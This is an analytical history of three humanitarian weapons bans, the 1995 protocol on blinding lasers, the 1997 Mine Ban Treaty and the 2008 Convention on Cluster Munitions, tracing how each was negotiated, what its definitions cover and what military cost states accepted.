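The Red Cross wanted to ban blinding by any weapon. The first line of its 1994 proposal, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", did not mention lasers. Several governments were willing to ban only blinding by laser, so the draft of January 1995 combined the approaches. It prohibited both the use of laser beams against eyesight as a method of warfare and lasers "primarily designed" to blind, but exempted incidental blinding.

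Britain and the United States objected to the clause on method because they feared that soldiers whose range finders accidentally blinded someone would be charged with war crimes. Britain said it would have to restrict its range finders, which would make its other weapons less accurate. Germany answered that governments should worry about soldiers being blinded rather than prosecuted. Peters points out that courts often have to decide whether an act was intentional, and that the draft already exempted accidents. That is a good legal answer, but it only offers soldiers a defence at trial, and the two governments wanted more assurance than that.

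Germany then proposed prohibiting only orders to blind. China thought this too weak because it would not cover a soldier who blinded people on his own initiative. On the evening of 3 October, a few delegations met informally at Sweden's request and produced a compromise, which they presented as the only one possible. It replaced the ban on blinding as a method of warfare with a duty on governments to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness when their forces use lasers.

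Britain and the United States had won the main point, since the protocol bans a type of weapon rather than the practice of deliberate blinding. Mexico and Ecuador, on the other side, tried to extend it through interpretation by declaring that it prohibited deliberate blinding, and the American delegation objected to such statements. In November 1995 a US Army lawyer wrote that states had meant to prohibit only mass blinding and had not made it illegal to blind an individual soldier. Perry rejected that reading after Leahy and Evans protested. But his letter, as Peters reports it, was about weapons designed to blind, so it left open whether a soldier may lawfully use some other laser to blind someone.

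### Four lasers under the text

Article 1 prohibits using any laser weapon "specifically designed" to permanently blind people with unenhanced vision, whether that is its only combat function or one of several. People who wear glasses or contact lenses count as having unenhanced vision. The article also forbids transferring such weapons to anyone. The clause about combat functions settles an argument over the word "specifically", which the French delegation took to mean "exclusively". The Americans said that the word also covered a weapon with several functions, and the Red Cross insisted on writing that explanation into the treaty. Without the clause, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second use.

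Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible and uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling. It defines serious disability as visual acuity below 20/200, measured using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from something that people with normal sight can see from 200 feet. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required a worse injury. An eye specialist, Professor Marshall, told delegates that the scale measures blurred vision and suits cataracts better than holes burned in a retina. He recommended describing the disability in words. Some delegations insisted on a number so that they could establish a violation, and one said that its weapons designers needed it. The article includes both a description and a number. Because acuity is measured using both eyes, a soldier who loses one eye and sees well with the other is not blind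 under the treaty. The number also does not account for lost field of vision.

Article 1 covers lasers purpose-built to blind, such as the ZM-87. The ZM-87 could also damage sensors, but its maker, Norinco, advertised eye injury as a major application, and Article 1 applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. A state may still build and store such a weapon. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification measures, which the protocol lacks. Few manufacturers will be as candid as Norinco, so in a less obvious case a critic would need design documents or test results to show that the weapon was designed to blind.

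An ordinary laser range finder is lawful because it isn't designed to blind. If it blinds someone by accident, Article 3 exempts the injury as an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate use. Article 2 still requires precautions, which include training and could include range finders that use safer wavelengths. The text is less clear when a soldier deliberately aims the range finder at an enemy's eyes. Article 3 doesn't exempt the injury, since it isn't incidental, but Article 1 doesn't cover the device either. The duty to take precautions bars a government from ordering such attacks, but it doesn't bind the soldier directly, as a ban on deliberate blinding as a method of warfare would have.

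Article 1 also does not cover a dazzler designed only to overwhelm a person's sight for a short time. But a beam that dazzles at a distance can burn the retina at closer range. Two laser specialists quoted by Human Rights Watch thought it almost impossible to dazzle people in daylight without permanent harm. Later devices used lower power. In 2006 US Army lawyers approved several green dazzlers for warning drivers at checkpoints, although these could injure an eye within roughly 8 to 18 metres. Whether a government has taken feasible precautions therefore depends partly on the distance at which its soldiers use a dazzler.

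The protocol leaves the most room for anti-sensor lasers. Using one to overload a camera is lawful. A beam aimed at binoculars blinds the person using them and leaves the glass undamaged, yet Article 3 mentions "laser systems used against optical equipment" among the legitimate uses. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding somebody through binoculars is direct and deliberate, not incidental. This is convincing, but it only removes an excuse for using the weapon that way. Whether the weapon itself is banned depends on Article 1, which protects only unenhanced vision. Binoculars enhance vision, so the ban's wording would not cover a laser designed solely to blind people through them. A critic's best argument would be that a beam strong enough for that purpose also blinds the naked eye, and that its designers intended both.

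### How much the ban cost

As far as we know, the United States gave up the most, including weapons that its Army and Marine Corps still wanted. By 1995 it had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons, according to estimates that Peters cites. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 rifle-mounted lasers in a programme worth $275 million, and the Marine Corps ranked a similar weapon fourteenth among 29 items it needed for close combat.

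The ban may also have held back some lawful weapons, since developers evidently worried about more than the treaty's wording. *Optical warfare*, a 1997 trade article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reported that the ban had slowed or redirected work on anti-sensor lasers as well. A reader replied in the same magazine's *Dont hinder development of laser countermeasures* that no international law explicitly banned anti-personnel lasers and that the Army's 1988 opinion remained the American position.

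Still, the armies that gave up blinding lasers lost little of military value. After two decades of work the United States had not fully fielded any system, and in July 1995 the Army admitted that it had not yet developed tactics for using one. Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people in the programmes that the lasers would add little to an army that already had accurate long-range weapons. Human Rights Watch was campaigning for a ban, but Goldblat, in *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, also judged the lasers' military utility limited, and Lodal's remark about requirements suggests the same.

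States also kept the lasers they depended on, which the United States had made a condition. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, which presents the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, quotes the American delegation's refusal to accept limits on lasers for targeting, range finding or countering optical devices. Armies therefore gave up less than they would have under a ban that made them replace the range finders on their tanks.

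Accepting the ban also protected a state's own troops. The experts who met in 1991 expected rich countries to keep a monopoly on blinding lasers for 20 or 30 years at most. The US Marine Corps already feared that enemies with adjustable lasers would make it dangerous for marines to use binoculars or even look towards the other side. An army that relies heavily on optics has much to lose if anyone can buy cheap blinding weapons, so American commanders had self-interested reasons to support the ban.

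## Leaving the consensus forum: anti-personnel landmines

The Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers in October 1995 had met mainly to deal with landmines, but it adjourned without agreeing on them. Nearly every army had anti-personnel mines and knew how to lay them, whereas hardly any had lasers built to blind. Supporters of a total ban on mines still got one by leaving the CCW and going ahead without the United States, Russia and China. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the ban, five years after six organisations had founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL).

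### A weapon that its victim sets off

Soldiers aim most weapons when they fire them, but they lay a mine and leave, and whoever comes along sets it off. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), anti-personnel mines explode under a pressure of about 5 to 50 kilograms, so a child is often heavy enough. Other mines throw out metal fragments when somebody catches a tripwire. Both kinds explode whether a soldier or a farmer triggers them.

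Mines also stay dangerous after a war ends. In the 1990s, mines from the Second World War were still injuring people in Libya and Europe. The UN estimated that a mine was at least ten times more likely to kill or injure a civilian after a war than a combatant during it. A mine that sold for $3 cost between $200 and $1,000 to clear. In 1994 UN teams removed about 85,000 mines, while armies and guerrillas laid an estimated two to five million.

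Campaigners could therefore call mines indiscriminate by nature. Officers replied that careless users were at fault. At a Red Cross meeting in January 1994, military experts unanimously called the mine a legitimate weapon with no viable substitute, and blamed irregular forces for most of the harm. On this view, a disciplined army fences, maps and guards its minefields, and clears them afterwards. Engineers also responded with "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. These reduce the danger after a war, but while active they still explode under soldiers and civilians alike.

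### Who did what in the campaign

Much of the early evidence came from people who treated the injured or cleared mines. Robin Coupland, a Red Cross surgeon, published a 1989 paper on amputation after mine injuries and a 1991 paper in the *British Medical Journal* on the mine injuries seen in Red Cross hospitals. Rae McGrath, who founded the British clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, co-wrote an article on mine injuries for the same journal in 1991. Campaigners exhibited photographs of survivors, so that officials saw the people injured as well as the numbers. The ICBL later proposed the treaty clause on helping survivors return to work and social life.

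The ICBL's members concentrated on lobbying their own governments. Rosy Cave, in a chapter of Borrie and Martin Randin's *Disarmament as Humanitarian Action* (2006), describes how American groups worked with Senator Leahy and Representative Evans on the first national moratorium on mine exports, in 1992. Handicap International, one of the founding organisations, pressed France to request the conference that met in Vienna. Its Belgian branch alerted members of parliament to the problem, and in March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban mines.

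The Red Cross decided to support a total ban in February 1994. According to *The Banning of Anti-personnel Landmines*, the public campaign it launched in 1995 was unlike anything it had done before. Maslen and Herby (1998) explain in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* that the ICBL could criticise governments by name, which the Red Cross avoids to stay neutral. They add that the Red Cross could reach military circles often closed to activists, because it employed former officers who worked with armies on the law of war.

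Middle-sized states handled the tasks that only governments could. Austria drafted the treaty, Canada set the deadline, Norway hosted the final conference, and a South African diplomat chaired it. Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands each included a campaigner in their official delegation.

### The Red Cross study of military utility

Defence ministries had rarely had to prove that mines were useful. The Red Cross could find no published study of how well mines had worked in past wars, so it commissioned one from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had advised the UN on mine clearance. He used only open sources to examine 26 conflicts since 1940, and compared what mines had done with what they were supposed to do under military doctrine. A group of officers met in Geneva in February 1996, added material and unanimously endorsed the study's conclusions.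 Fifty-five officers from 19 countries had endorsed them by August 1997.

Blagden found no war in which anti-personnel mines had a major role in the outcome. In 1991 American planners expected to need 18 hours to break through Iraqi defences, but the 1st Infantry Division breached them in two. In Rhodesia, infiltrators with shovels crossed a border minefield 25 metres wide in about two hours. The authorities widened it to 300 metres and then to two kilometres, and people still got through. Mines also harmed the armies that laid them. In the Korean War, soldiers on the UN side wandered into their own minefields, and patrols were afraid to use the safe lanes.

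The study found that mines had marginal tactical value, provided troops kept the minefield under observation and fire, but that armies seldom used them in the way doctrine and the law required. India and Pakistan came closest to doing so, because they fought short wars and cleared their mines almost immediately.

Not everyone accepted this. A US Army briefing in 1995 had credited anti-personnel mines with saving American soldiers' lives. In a letter that the Red Cross printed in its study, Australia's defence minister objected to the study's account of Vietnam and insisted that Australian troops had fenced and recorded their minefields and cleared them before leaving.

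A more serious weakness is that Blagden asked whether mines had decided wars. Few weapons do that on their own, and armies mainly claimed that mines delay an attack until help arrives. He judged the effect of this delay to be small, but he couldn't see classified records. The Red Cross had also publicly supported a ban two years earlier, and the officers who signed were volunteers, not a representative sample. But a 1994 study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses also found anti-personnel mines much less useful than anti-tank mines. The evidence undermined the claim that mines were indispensable, but it didn't prove that armies would lose nothing by giving them up. In October 1999, nearly two years after Canada signed the ban, its Department of National Defence was still studying how the loss of mines would affect land forces (*Historical Uses Study*, 1999).

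### What the CCW could agree on

The conference resumed in Geneva in January 1996 and ended on 3 May with a revised protocol on mines. It covered civil wars as well as wars between states, and it prohibited anti-personnel mines that ordinary detectors cannot find. Armies could lay "dumb" mines, which stay active indefinitely, only inside fenced, marked and guarded areas. Mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery had to destroy themselves. Goldblat points out that states could postpone complying with the detection rule, possibly for more than ten years, and that the text encouraged the production of self-destructing mines. Armies that could afford self-destructing mines therefore gave up very little.

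The protocol also defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. The Red Cross opposed the word "primarily" because a government could claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other main purpose. According to the ICRC study, many governments came to the conference wanting rules that fit the mines they already owned or made. Because the conference decided by consensus, each of them could hold out for such rules, although more than 40 states already favoured a total ban.

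### The Ottawa Process

As the conference closed, Canada invited governments that supported a ban to a strategy meeting in Ottawa. Fifty took part in October 1996, and another 24 sent observers. On the last day the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called on all governments to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty. His call surprised the governments in the room, and it was far from certain that enough of them would come. But the deadline gave campaigners a date by which every government had to take a position, and left reluctant ones little time to delay the treaty.

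Austria circulated a first draft within weeks. In December the UN General Assembly voted 157 to none, with ten abstentions, to urge states to pursue a ban, though this committed nobody to Axworthy's timetable. Delegations from 111 governments discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, and 121 met in Bonn in April to discuss verification.

The decisive step came in Brussels in June, when 97 of the 156 states present signed a declaration supporting a total ban and the December deadline. Only states that endorsed it could take part fully in the final conference, which opened in Oslo on 1 September. The rest could attend as observers without a vote. A government could still endorse the declaration and then try to weaken the treaty, so the voting rules mattered too.

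The rules for the Oslo negotiations, which Norway took from the conference that negotiated the 1977 Additional Protocols, let a two-thirds majority decide if consensus proved impossible. With 90 participants, a state that wanted to weaken the ban needed about sixty votes, whereas in the CCW a single state could block a ban. Velin (1997), in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*, reports that the chairman, Jacob Selebi, never held a vote. He judged where the majority stood, and delegations could count the likely votes themselves. African states, some of them among the most heavily mined in the world, made up about a third of the participants and insisted on a ban without exceptions.

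### What the treaty says

Under Article 1 of the Mine Ban Treaty, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. The first Austrian draft justified the ban on use by calling mines excessively injurious and indiscriminate. Some governments complained that this implied they had been breaking the law, so Austria removed it. The United States and Britain also tried to keep the preamble from suggesting that mines are indiscriminate in principle, but they failed, and the preamble bases the treaty partly on the principle of distinction. It does not say that mines were already illegal, so governments could give them up without admitting past wrongdoing, much as the Pentagon had done with its lasers.

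Article 2 drops the word "primarily" and defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The definition depends on who sets off the weapon, so a charge that sprays fragments in one direction is banned if it has a tripwire, but not if a soldier has to fire it with a switch. The negotiators also agreed that a home-made device counts if it works like a mine. Australia proposed to exempt any mine whose effects could be limited to combatants. The other delegations declined, partly because they knew of no such mine in existence or under development.

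Anti-tank mines remain lawful, even with an anti-handling device, which explodes when someone tries to move the mine. It is disputed whether this exemption covers mines that an innocent touch can set off. Several states argued that such mines are really anti-personnel mines, but the treaty does not say so explicitly.

A party has four years to destroy its stockpile, except for a small number of mines kept for training deminers, and ten years to clear mined land, with extensions if needed. It must report its progress every year. It may not attach reservations to the treaty. It may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

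### The American request for exceptions

The United States had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva that includes Russia and China and also works by consensus. That body failed even to begin talks on mines. On 18 August 1997 the Clinton administration announced that it would go to Oslo after all. Leklem, in *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, lists what it wanted:

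- an exception for the Korean Peninsula;
- a definition that would allow American anti-tank systems containing anti-personnel mines;
- stronger verification;
- a delay, either of the whole treaty until most producers and users had ratified it, or of some provisions for nine years.

The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, adds that the administration sought an opt-out clause and a right to make reservations, and presented its amendments as a single package.

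The argument for Korea was stronger. The White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997) explained that 37,000 American troops and their South Korean allies faced nearly a million North Korean soldiers, with Seoul only 27 miles from the border. Mines would slow an attack until aircraft and reinforcements arrived. South Korean troops fenced and watched the minefields, which therefore nearly met the conditions under which the Red Cross study had accepted that mines might be of some use. But American forces planned to lay more mines if war broke out, and would rely on those outside marked areas to self-destruct within 15 days.

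The treaty allows an anti-handling device that is part of an anti-tank mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The American anti-tank systems instead scattered separate anti-personnel mines around the anti-tank mines, so the US delegation asked to add "near" to the definition. One negotiator compared this to "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". In his White House *Remarks by the President on Land Mines* (1997), Clinton complained that the treaty protected other countries' anti-tank systems but not American ones. He had a point, since both designs stop enemy soldiers from clearing anti-tank mines by hand. But a separate anti-personnel mine can also kill a passer-by who never touches the anti-tank mine, which the treaty was meant to prevent.

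During the conference the United States dropped its request for a special exception for Korea and asked instead for a nine-year delay that would have covered Korea. The Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton to suggest that he drop every demand except a long delay, and the ICBL denounced even that. On 16 September the American delegation asked for another 24 hours to find support. RFE/RL (1997) reported that the delegation's leader, Eric Newsom, announced the next day that he had failed. Clinton then said he could not sign because the treaty had no transition period and would ban the anti-tank systems. The conference adopted the text on 18 September.

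### Whether the price was too high

Supporters of the ban got a short rule without exceptions, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* noted that many of the main producers would not sign, and that mines hardly affected nearly three-quarters of the expected signatories. Clinton argued that the problem would never be solved until the producers stopped making, selling and using mines. A senior diplomat told Velin that the details of the text amounted to telling Russia, China and India "to go away".

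This criticism of how the United States was handled is stronger in hindsight. The delay the country wanted would have ended in about 2006. In 1998 the administration said the United States would sign by then if it had found alternatives to its mines, but it has never signed. Allowing American mines in Korea for nine more years looks like a small concession compared with almost three decades without an American signature. Russia's absence was also harmful, because states that gave up their mines had a neighbour that kept its own, and several have since left the treaty for that reason.

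Supporters of the strict text had good reasons to refuse concessions to the United States. Delegates in Oslo expected Russia and China to reject any unambiguous ban for the foreseeable future, so concessions would have gained one signature at most. Other governments would also have wanted exceptions. Venezuela asked to keep the right to use mines when its security was seriously threatened, and an exception for Korea would have given every state with a tense border an argument for one of its own. States not ready for a ban could still accept the revised CCW protocol.

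Most wavering states signed the treaty in December despite its strict text, including Australia and Japan, which had wanted to accommodate the United States. Human Rights Watch (2011) recalls that 89 states adopted the treaty in Oslo and that most campaigners hoped only to keep those 89. It credits the Nobel Peace Prize, which the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won that October, with raising the number to 122 signatories.

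Supporters also expected the ban to influence states that stayed out. Maslen and Herby point out that some countries took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol against gas, and that two major powers voted against the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, yet most states came to observe both rules. Garcia (2015), in *Humanitarian security regimes*, quotes a Geneva activist: "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." One of her examples is American restraint over blinding lasers, but the United States had joined the protocol banning them in 2009. It showed restraint on mines for years but then loosened its policy, so such influence is a poor substitute for membership.

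The strict text therefore did little to keep out Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which were unlikely to join any real ban. The American case is harder to judge. A delay alone might have been worth accepting, but the United States never agreed to settle for one, and Clinton said he could never give up the anti-tank systems. Even if he had signed, the Senate would have had to consent, and in 1999 it rejected the nuclear test ban treaty he had signed three years earlier. Supporters would have had to weaken the ban for everyone in return for an American promise that might never have become binding.

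## Drawing the line inside a class of weapons: cluster munitions

The governments that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 refused to exempt any type. Ten years later, many of the same governments wanted to keep their newer cluster munitions, which they said were reliable enough to do civilians little harm. Opponents therefore had to argue about where to draw a line within a class of weapons, and who had to prove which side a particular weapon fell on.

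### How a cluster munition works

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or large bomb that scatters smaller bombs, called submunitions or bomblets. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes an Israeli artillery shell that carries 49 M85 bomblets. The gun crew sets a timer so that the shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground. A powder charge pushes the bomblets out of the back, and the shell's spin spreads them. Each bomblet weighs 292 grams and should explode on impact, piercing any armour beneath it and throwing out about 1,200 fragments.

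The bomblets from one shell can cover a circle up to 100 metres in radius, or about three hectares. This lets an army hit scattered troops and vehicles without knowing exactly where each one is. But gunners cannot steer individual bomblets away from civilians inside the circle, a problem critics call the weapon's wide-area effect.

Critics also object that some bomblets fail to explode. These duds lie on the ground until somebody clears them or sets them off. *Cluster Munitions*, a chapter in an online course on arms control, notes that bomblets from the Vietnam War killed or injured 47 people in Laos between 2021 and 2023.

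Even a small failure rate leaves many duds, because armies fire so many bomblets. A full launcher holds 12 American M26 rockets with 644 bomblets each, so one salvo releases 7,728. In April 2003 a British defence minister told Parliament that between 5% and 10% of these bomblets failed (Hansard, 2003), which means between 386 and 773 duds per salvo. At 1%, the rate that manufacturers of newer types were promising, a salvo would still leave 77.

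Defenders of cluster munitions reply that every kind of ammunition sometimes fails. *Notice of Re-release* (2025), which the mine clearance charity Norwegian People's Aid issued with a new edition of the M85 study after Lithuania left the treaty, responds by comparing how many duds different missiles would leave. If 10% of all warheads fail, whatever their size, 500 missiles with a single warhead each leave 50 duds, while 500 missiles carrying 950 bomblets each leave 47,500. A child can also pick up a bomblet, but not a large warhead buried in the earth.

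### From Lebanon to Oslo

In December 1999, Human Rights Watch asked governments to suspend all use of cluster munitions, as The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions* recalls. The CCW's members responded in 2003 with Protocol V, which covers unexploded munitions but does not ban any weapon. For the next three years, they only renewed their mandate to discuss the subject.

In 2006 Israel and the armed group Hezbollah fought a 34-day war in Lebanon. The UN's mine action centre there estimated, from Israeli press reports, that about four million bomblets had landed in southern Lebanon. It thought a 25% failure rate was realistic, which would mean about a million duds. Most of the bomblets were old American types.

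Norway was already having doubts about its own cluster munitions. For years the government had believed that fewer than 1% of the bomblets would fail to explode, but media reports weakened its confidence. According to a chronology by Human Rights Watch, the defence ministry suspended use of the weapons in May 2006 until it had tested them further. Norway then led the campaign for a ban. It is hard to argue that it did so because it had no use for the weapons, since an annex to *M85* puts its stock at 53,000 cluster shells, 40% of its artillery ammunition.

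The CCW's members held a review conference in November 2006. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Borrie attended many of the talks as a UN researcher, and Norway paid for his history. Six states asked for a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, and 25 supported a Swedish declaration against cluster munitions that were, for example, unreliable or inaccurate. Britain instead negotiated a text with China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The text provided only for more discussion of existing law and of the weapons' reliability. The conference decided by consensus, so it could adopt nothing stronger than these states would accept, and it adopted the British text.

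The day before the conference closed, the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced that Norway would host a meeting to start work on a ban outside the CCW. The American delegation said it was disappointed. The head of the British delegation complained that Norway had undermined the compromise after all the work that had gone into it.

The Norwegians hoped that about 30 governments would come to Oslo in February 2007, and 49 did. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil stayed away from this meeting and the later ones. Britain came, although its foreign minister had written that she did not want a "parallel track" to the CCW, underlining the word "not". Støre wanted Britain there because its presence made it harder for other allies to call the initiative hostile to NATO. Forty-six governments endorsed a declaration that committed them to conclude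 a treaty by the end of 2008. The conferences that followed in Lima, Vienna, Wellington and Dublin are known as the Oslo Process.

### Who had to prove what

In the Oslo declaration, governments promised to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". The declaration did not specify which ones, so a government could sign it and still expect to keep its own. According to Borrie, Sweden and Switzerland seemed determined to keep theirs, arguing that very few of their bomblets failed to explode.

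Campaigners disagreed about this too. The leaders of the Cluster Munition Coalition, founded in 2003 as an alliance of activist groups, met in England in January 2007 to agree on what to demand. Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada wanted to call for a ban on inaccurate and unreliable cluster munitions, because more governments might support it. Others, including the coalition's coordinator, Thomas Nash, wanted to define cluster munitions and ban them all. They thought that sorting the weapons into good and bad types had kept the CCW talks going for years. The leaders settled on a compromise that hardly any of them liked.

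The second approach shaped the treaty. The Oslo negotiators started from a general definition that covered nearly all cluster munitions, so a government that wanted to keep a weapon had to propose an exclusion and defend it. If they had started with a list of bad types, critics would have had to show that each type belonged on it. Armies had come under pressure in the landmine campaign to show that they needed the weapon, but here they had to show that a particular type did not cause the harm, and military need was no evidence of that.

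Disarmament Diplomacy, a specialist journal, describes a loose "like-minded" group that formed in 2007 and included the American allies France, Germany and Japan. Some governments proposed to exempt bomblets with a self-destruct mechanism, which is meant to blow up a bomblet if its main fuze fails. Others also wanted a maximum failure rate, such as 1%.

These proposals dealt with duds but not with the wide-area effect. Campaigners had compared cluster munitions to landmines because a dud can also kill someone long after an attack, but by that reasoning a cluster munition that left no duds would be acceptable. They therefore put more emphasis on what the weapons did during an attack. They also needed independent evidence about the self-destruct mechanisms, since nearly all the available figures came from armies and manufacturers.

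### The M85 study

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 to fail less often than the American bomblets, and many experts considered it the most reliable of its kind. It has a fuze that fires on impact and a self-destruct mechanism that works after a delay. When British forces fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered finding two to four duds per shell, which would be 4% to 8%, but nobody had kept systematic records.

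Lebanon allowed a better test. King, a former British bomb disposal officer, worked with Dullum, of Norway's defence research institute, and Østern, of Norwegian People's Aid. They confirmed 19 sites where M85s had landed and examined six in detail. At four, a trained team searched the surface and the soil beneath. Three sites yielded enough evidence to calculate failure rates, which were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. At another site, the team found 20 duds in an area 50 metres square. If only 1% had failed, Israel would have had to hit that area with about 40 shells, but the ground showed no sign of such a heavy attack.

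The study also explains why the self-destruct mechanism didn't help more. The shell's spin helps arm the bomblet, but it varies with the charge the gunners use, and too much can break components. Some bomblets have their fuzes crushed as they leave the shell, while others collide in the air or lose the ribbon that should trail behind them. Such damage can stop a bomblet from arming, and then neither the impact fuze nor the self-destruct mechanism can fire. Manufacturers' tests tend to miss the problem because they usually take place on hard ground, where the impact fuze works well and hardly any bomblets need the self-destruct mechanism.

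Some sources quoted a much lower figure for the M85, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which excluded duds that had not armed. King and colleagues reject the distinction because rough handling can arm these duds and then set them off.

The sample was small and not random. Clearance teams had reported these sites because they had found duds there, so a shell whose bomblets all exploded would not have been included. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the work, and Østern was one of the Cluster Munition Coalition's three chairs. But the researchers left out shells that had failed to open properly, which removed 43 duds at one site and lowered the result. The choice of sites also can't easily explain a tenfold difference. A 10% failure rate means about five duds per shell. If each bomblet had only a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, fewer than one shell in 5,000 would leave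 that many. The figures are good evidence that the claimed rate was wrong, but they are not a reliable average for the whole war.

*Cluster Munitions* credits the study with ending the idea of a technical solution. That slightly overstates its effect, since the same chapter records that Australia, France, the Netherlands and Britain opposed a comprehensive ban until the end. But the study meant they could no longer rely on their best example. It also showed that a rule based on failure rates would be almost impossible to enforce, because the rate depends on the soil, the age of the ammunition and the gun crew as well as on the design.

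### The five requirements

The Diplomatic Conference for the Adoption of a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) agreed on the convention's text in Dublin on 30 May 2008. The convention bans the same activities as the Mine Ban Treaty and likewise allows no reservations. Article 2 covers any conventional munition that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, but excludes a few types, such as those that release only smoke or flares and those built solely for air defence.

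Article 2(2)(c) is the exclusion that governments fought over. It contains no failure rate and exempts a munition only if it has five design features, which are meant to avoid both indiscriminate area effects and the danger from duds. The Israeli shell with M85 bomblets has none of these features.

| What Article 2(2)(c) requires | Shell with M85 bomblets |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten submunitions | 49 |
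| More than 4 kilograms per submunition | 0.292 kilograms |
| Each submunition can detect and engage a single target | No; it explodes where it lands |
| Electronic self-destruct mechanism | Has a self-destruct mechanism, but not an electronic one |
| Electronic self-deactivation, for example through a battery that runs down | None |

Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell falls outside the ban, so Germany kept it after joining the treaty. The shell releases two heavy submunitions, which come down by parachute while their sensors search for a vehicle. Each submunition fires a metal slug at a vehicle if it finds one and is designed to destroy itself if it doesn't.

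The American CBU-97 bomb also searches for vehicles with infrared sensors, but it doesn't qualify for the exemption. A weapon must meet every requirement, including having "fewer than ten" submunitions. The CBU-97 releases ten canisters, each carrying four warheads, so it has too many whether one counts canisters or warheads. The ban also covers the CBU-105, which is the same bomb with a guidance kit.

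The limits of ten submunitions and four kilograms are somewhat arbitrary. Nobody has shown that nine submunitions are safe and ten are not, and a manufacturer could design a weapon to fall just inside the limits. But anyone with the weapon or its manual can check the number and weight of its submunitions, whereas measuring a failure rate in the field takes months of clearance work after a war. The treaty also requires no evidence of how well the excluded weapons perform in combat, although the M85 had shown how far combat results can differ from tests. Because each excluded weapon carries fewer than ten submunitions, the damage is limited if the makers are wrong again. Norwegian People's Aid evidently accepts these weapons, because its 2025 notice lists weapons with target sensors among the alternatives to cluster munitions.

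The CCW's members kept looking for a rule that the large military powers would accept. Disarmament Insight, a blog about the negotiations, described a draft of November 2011 that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. A rule based on age is easy to apply, but it mainly removes weapons that armies would soon retire anyway. The draft would not have covered the M85s that the researchers saw in Lebanon, which dated from 1990. The conference ended without adopting it.

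### Fighting alongside non-members

Article 1 forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. This worried governments whose forces often fight alongside American ones. A British officer on a joint staff might help plan an air campaign in which American aircraft drop cluster bombs, and could then face prosecution at home. Article 21(3) therefore allows members and their soldiers, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", to take part in military operations with non-members that might use the weapon.

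Activist groups criticised the clause because it seems to permit what Article 1 forbids. Some of them, and a number of governments, read it narrowly, so that a soldier may serve in a coalition with the United States but may not knowingly help with a cluster attack. They can point to Article 21(2), which obliges members to make their "best efforts" to discourage non-members from using cluster munitions. Helping with an attack, for example by refuelling the aircraft, would seem inconsistent with that duty.

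The wording better supports the broader reading, which Britain and Australia among others have preferred. "Notwithstanding" normally means that a clause overrides the one it mentions. Under Article 21(4), members in joint operations still may not develop, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions themselves, or expressly request their use where they alone control the choice of weapon. The list doesn't include assistance. It also forbids a member "itself" to stockpile, which leaves room to argue that an ally may store its own cluster munitions on the member's territory.

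The clause probably made it easier for NATO members to join. Britain, France and the Netherlands ratified the treaty, which banned every cluster munition they owned, including some they had bought recently. The treaty entered into force on 1 August 2010 (The Monitor, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2019*).

### Why the ban came in 2008

Critics had called cluster bombs inhumane since the Vietnam War, and governments discussed them in the 1970s without agreeing on any rule. The political scientist Elvira Rosert (2018) attributes this early failure to low salience, meaning that the issue received too little attention. Both incendiary weapons and cluster munitions entered the negotiations with a reputation for being especially inhumane, but only incendiary weapons got a rule in 1980. In her account, attention affects whether activists adopt an issue, how many people they can mobilise and how much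 pressure governments feel. It also affects framing, because even a shocking description of a weapon has little effect if few people hear it.

Rosert's dissertation offers a further reason, arguing that a rule against one weapon can hold back a rule against another, according to *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a project page from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (HSFK). Tannenwald had noticed such a side effect of the nuclear taboo. Rosert used several thousand documents from 1945 to 2008 to test whether the rules on incendiary weapons and landmines had a similar effect on cluster munitions.

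On this view, conditions for a campaign against cluster munitions were better by 2006. The landmine campaign had won its treaty and no longer competed for the same attention. That December the International Campaign to Ban Landmines added cluster munitions to its work, and soon hired a campaigner on the issue with Norwegian money. Pictures and casualty reports from Lebanon brought the public attention that had been missing.

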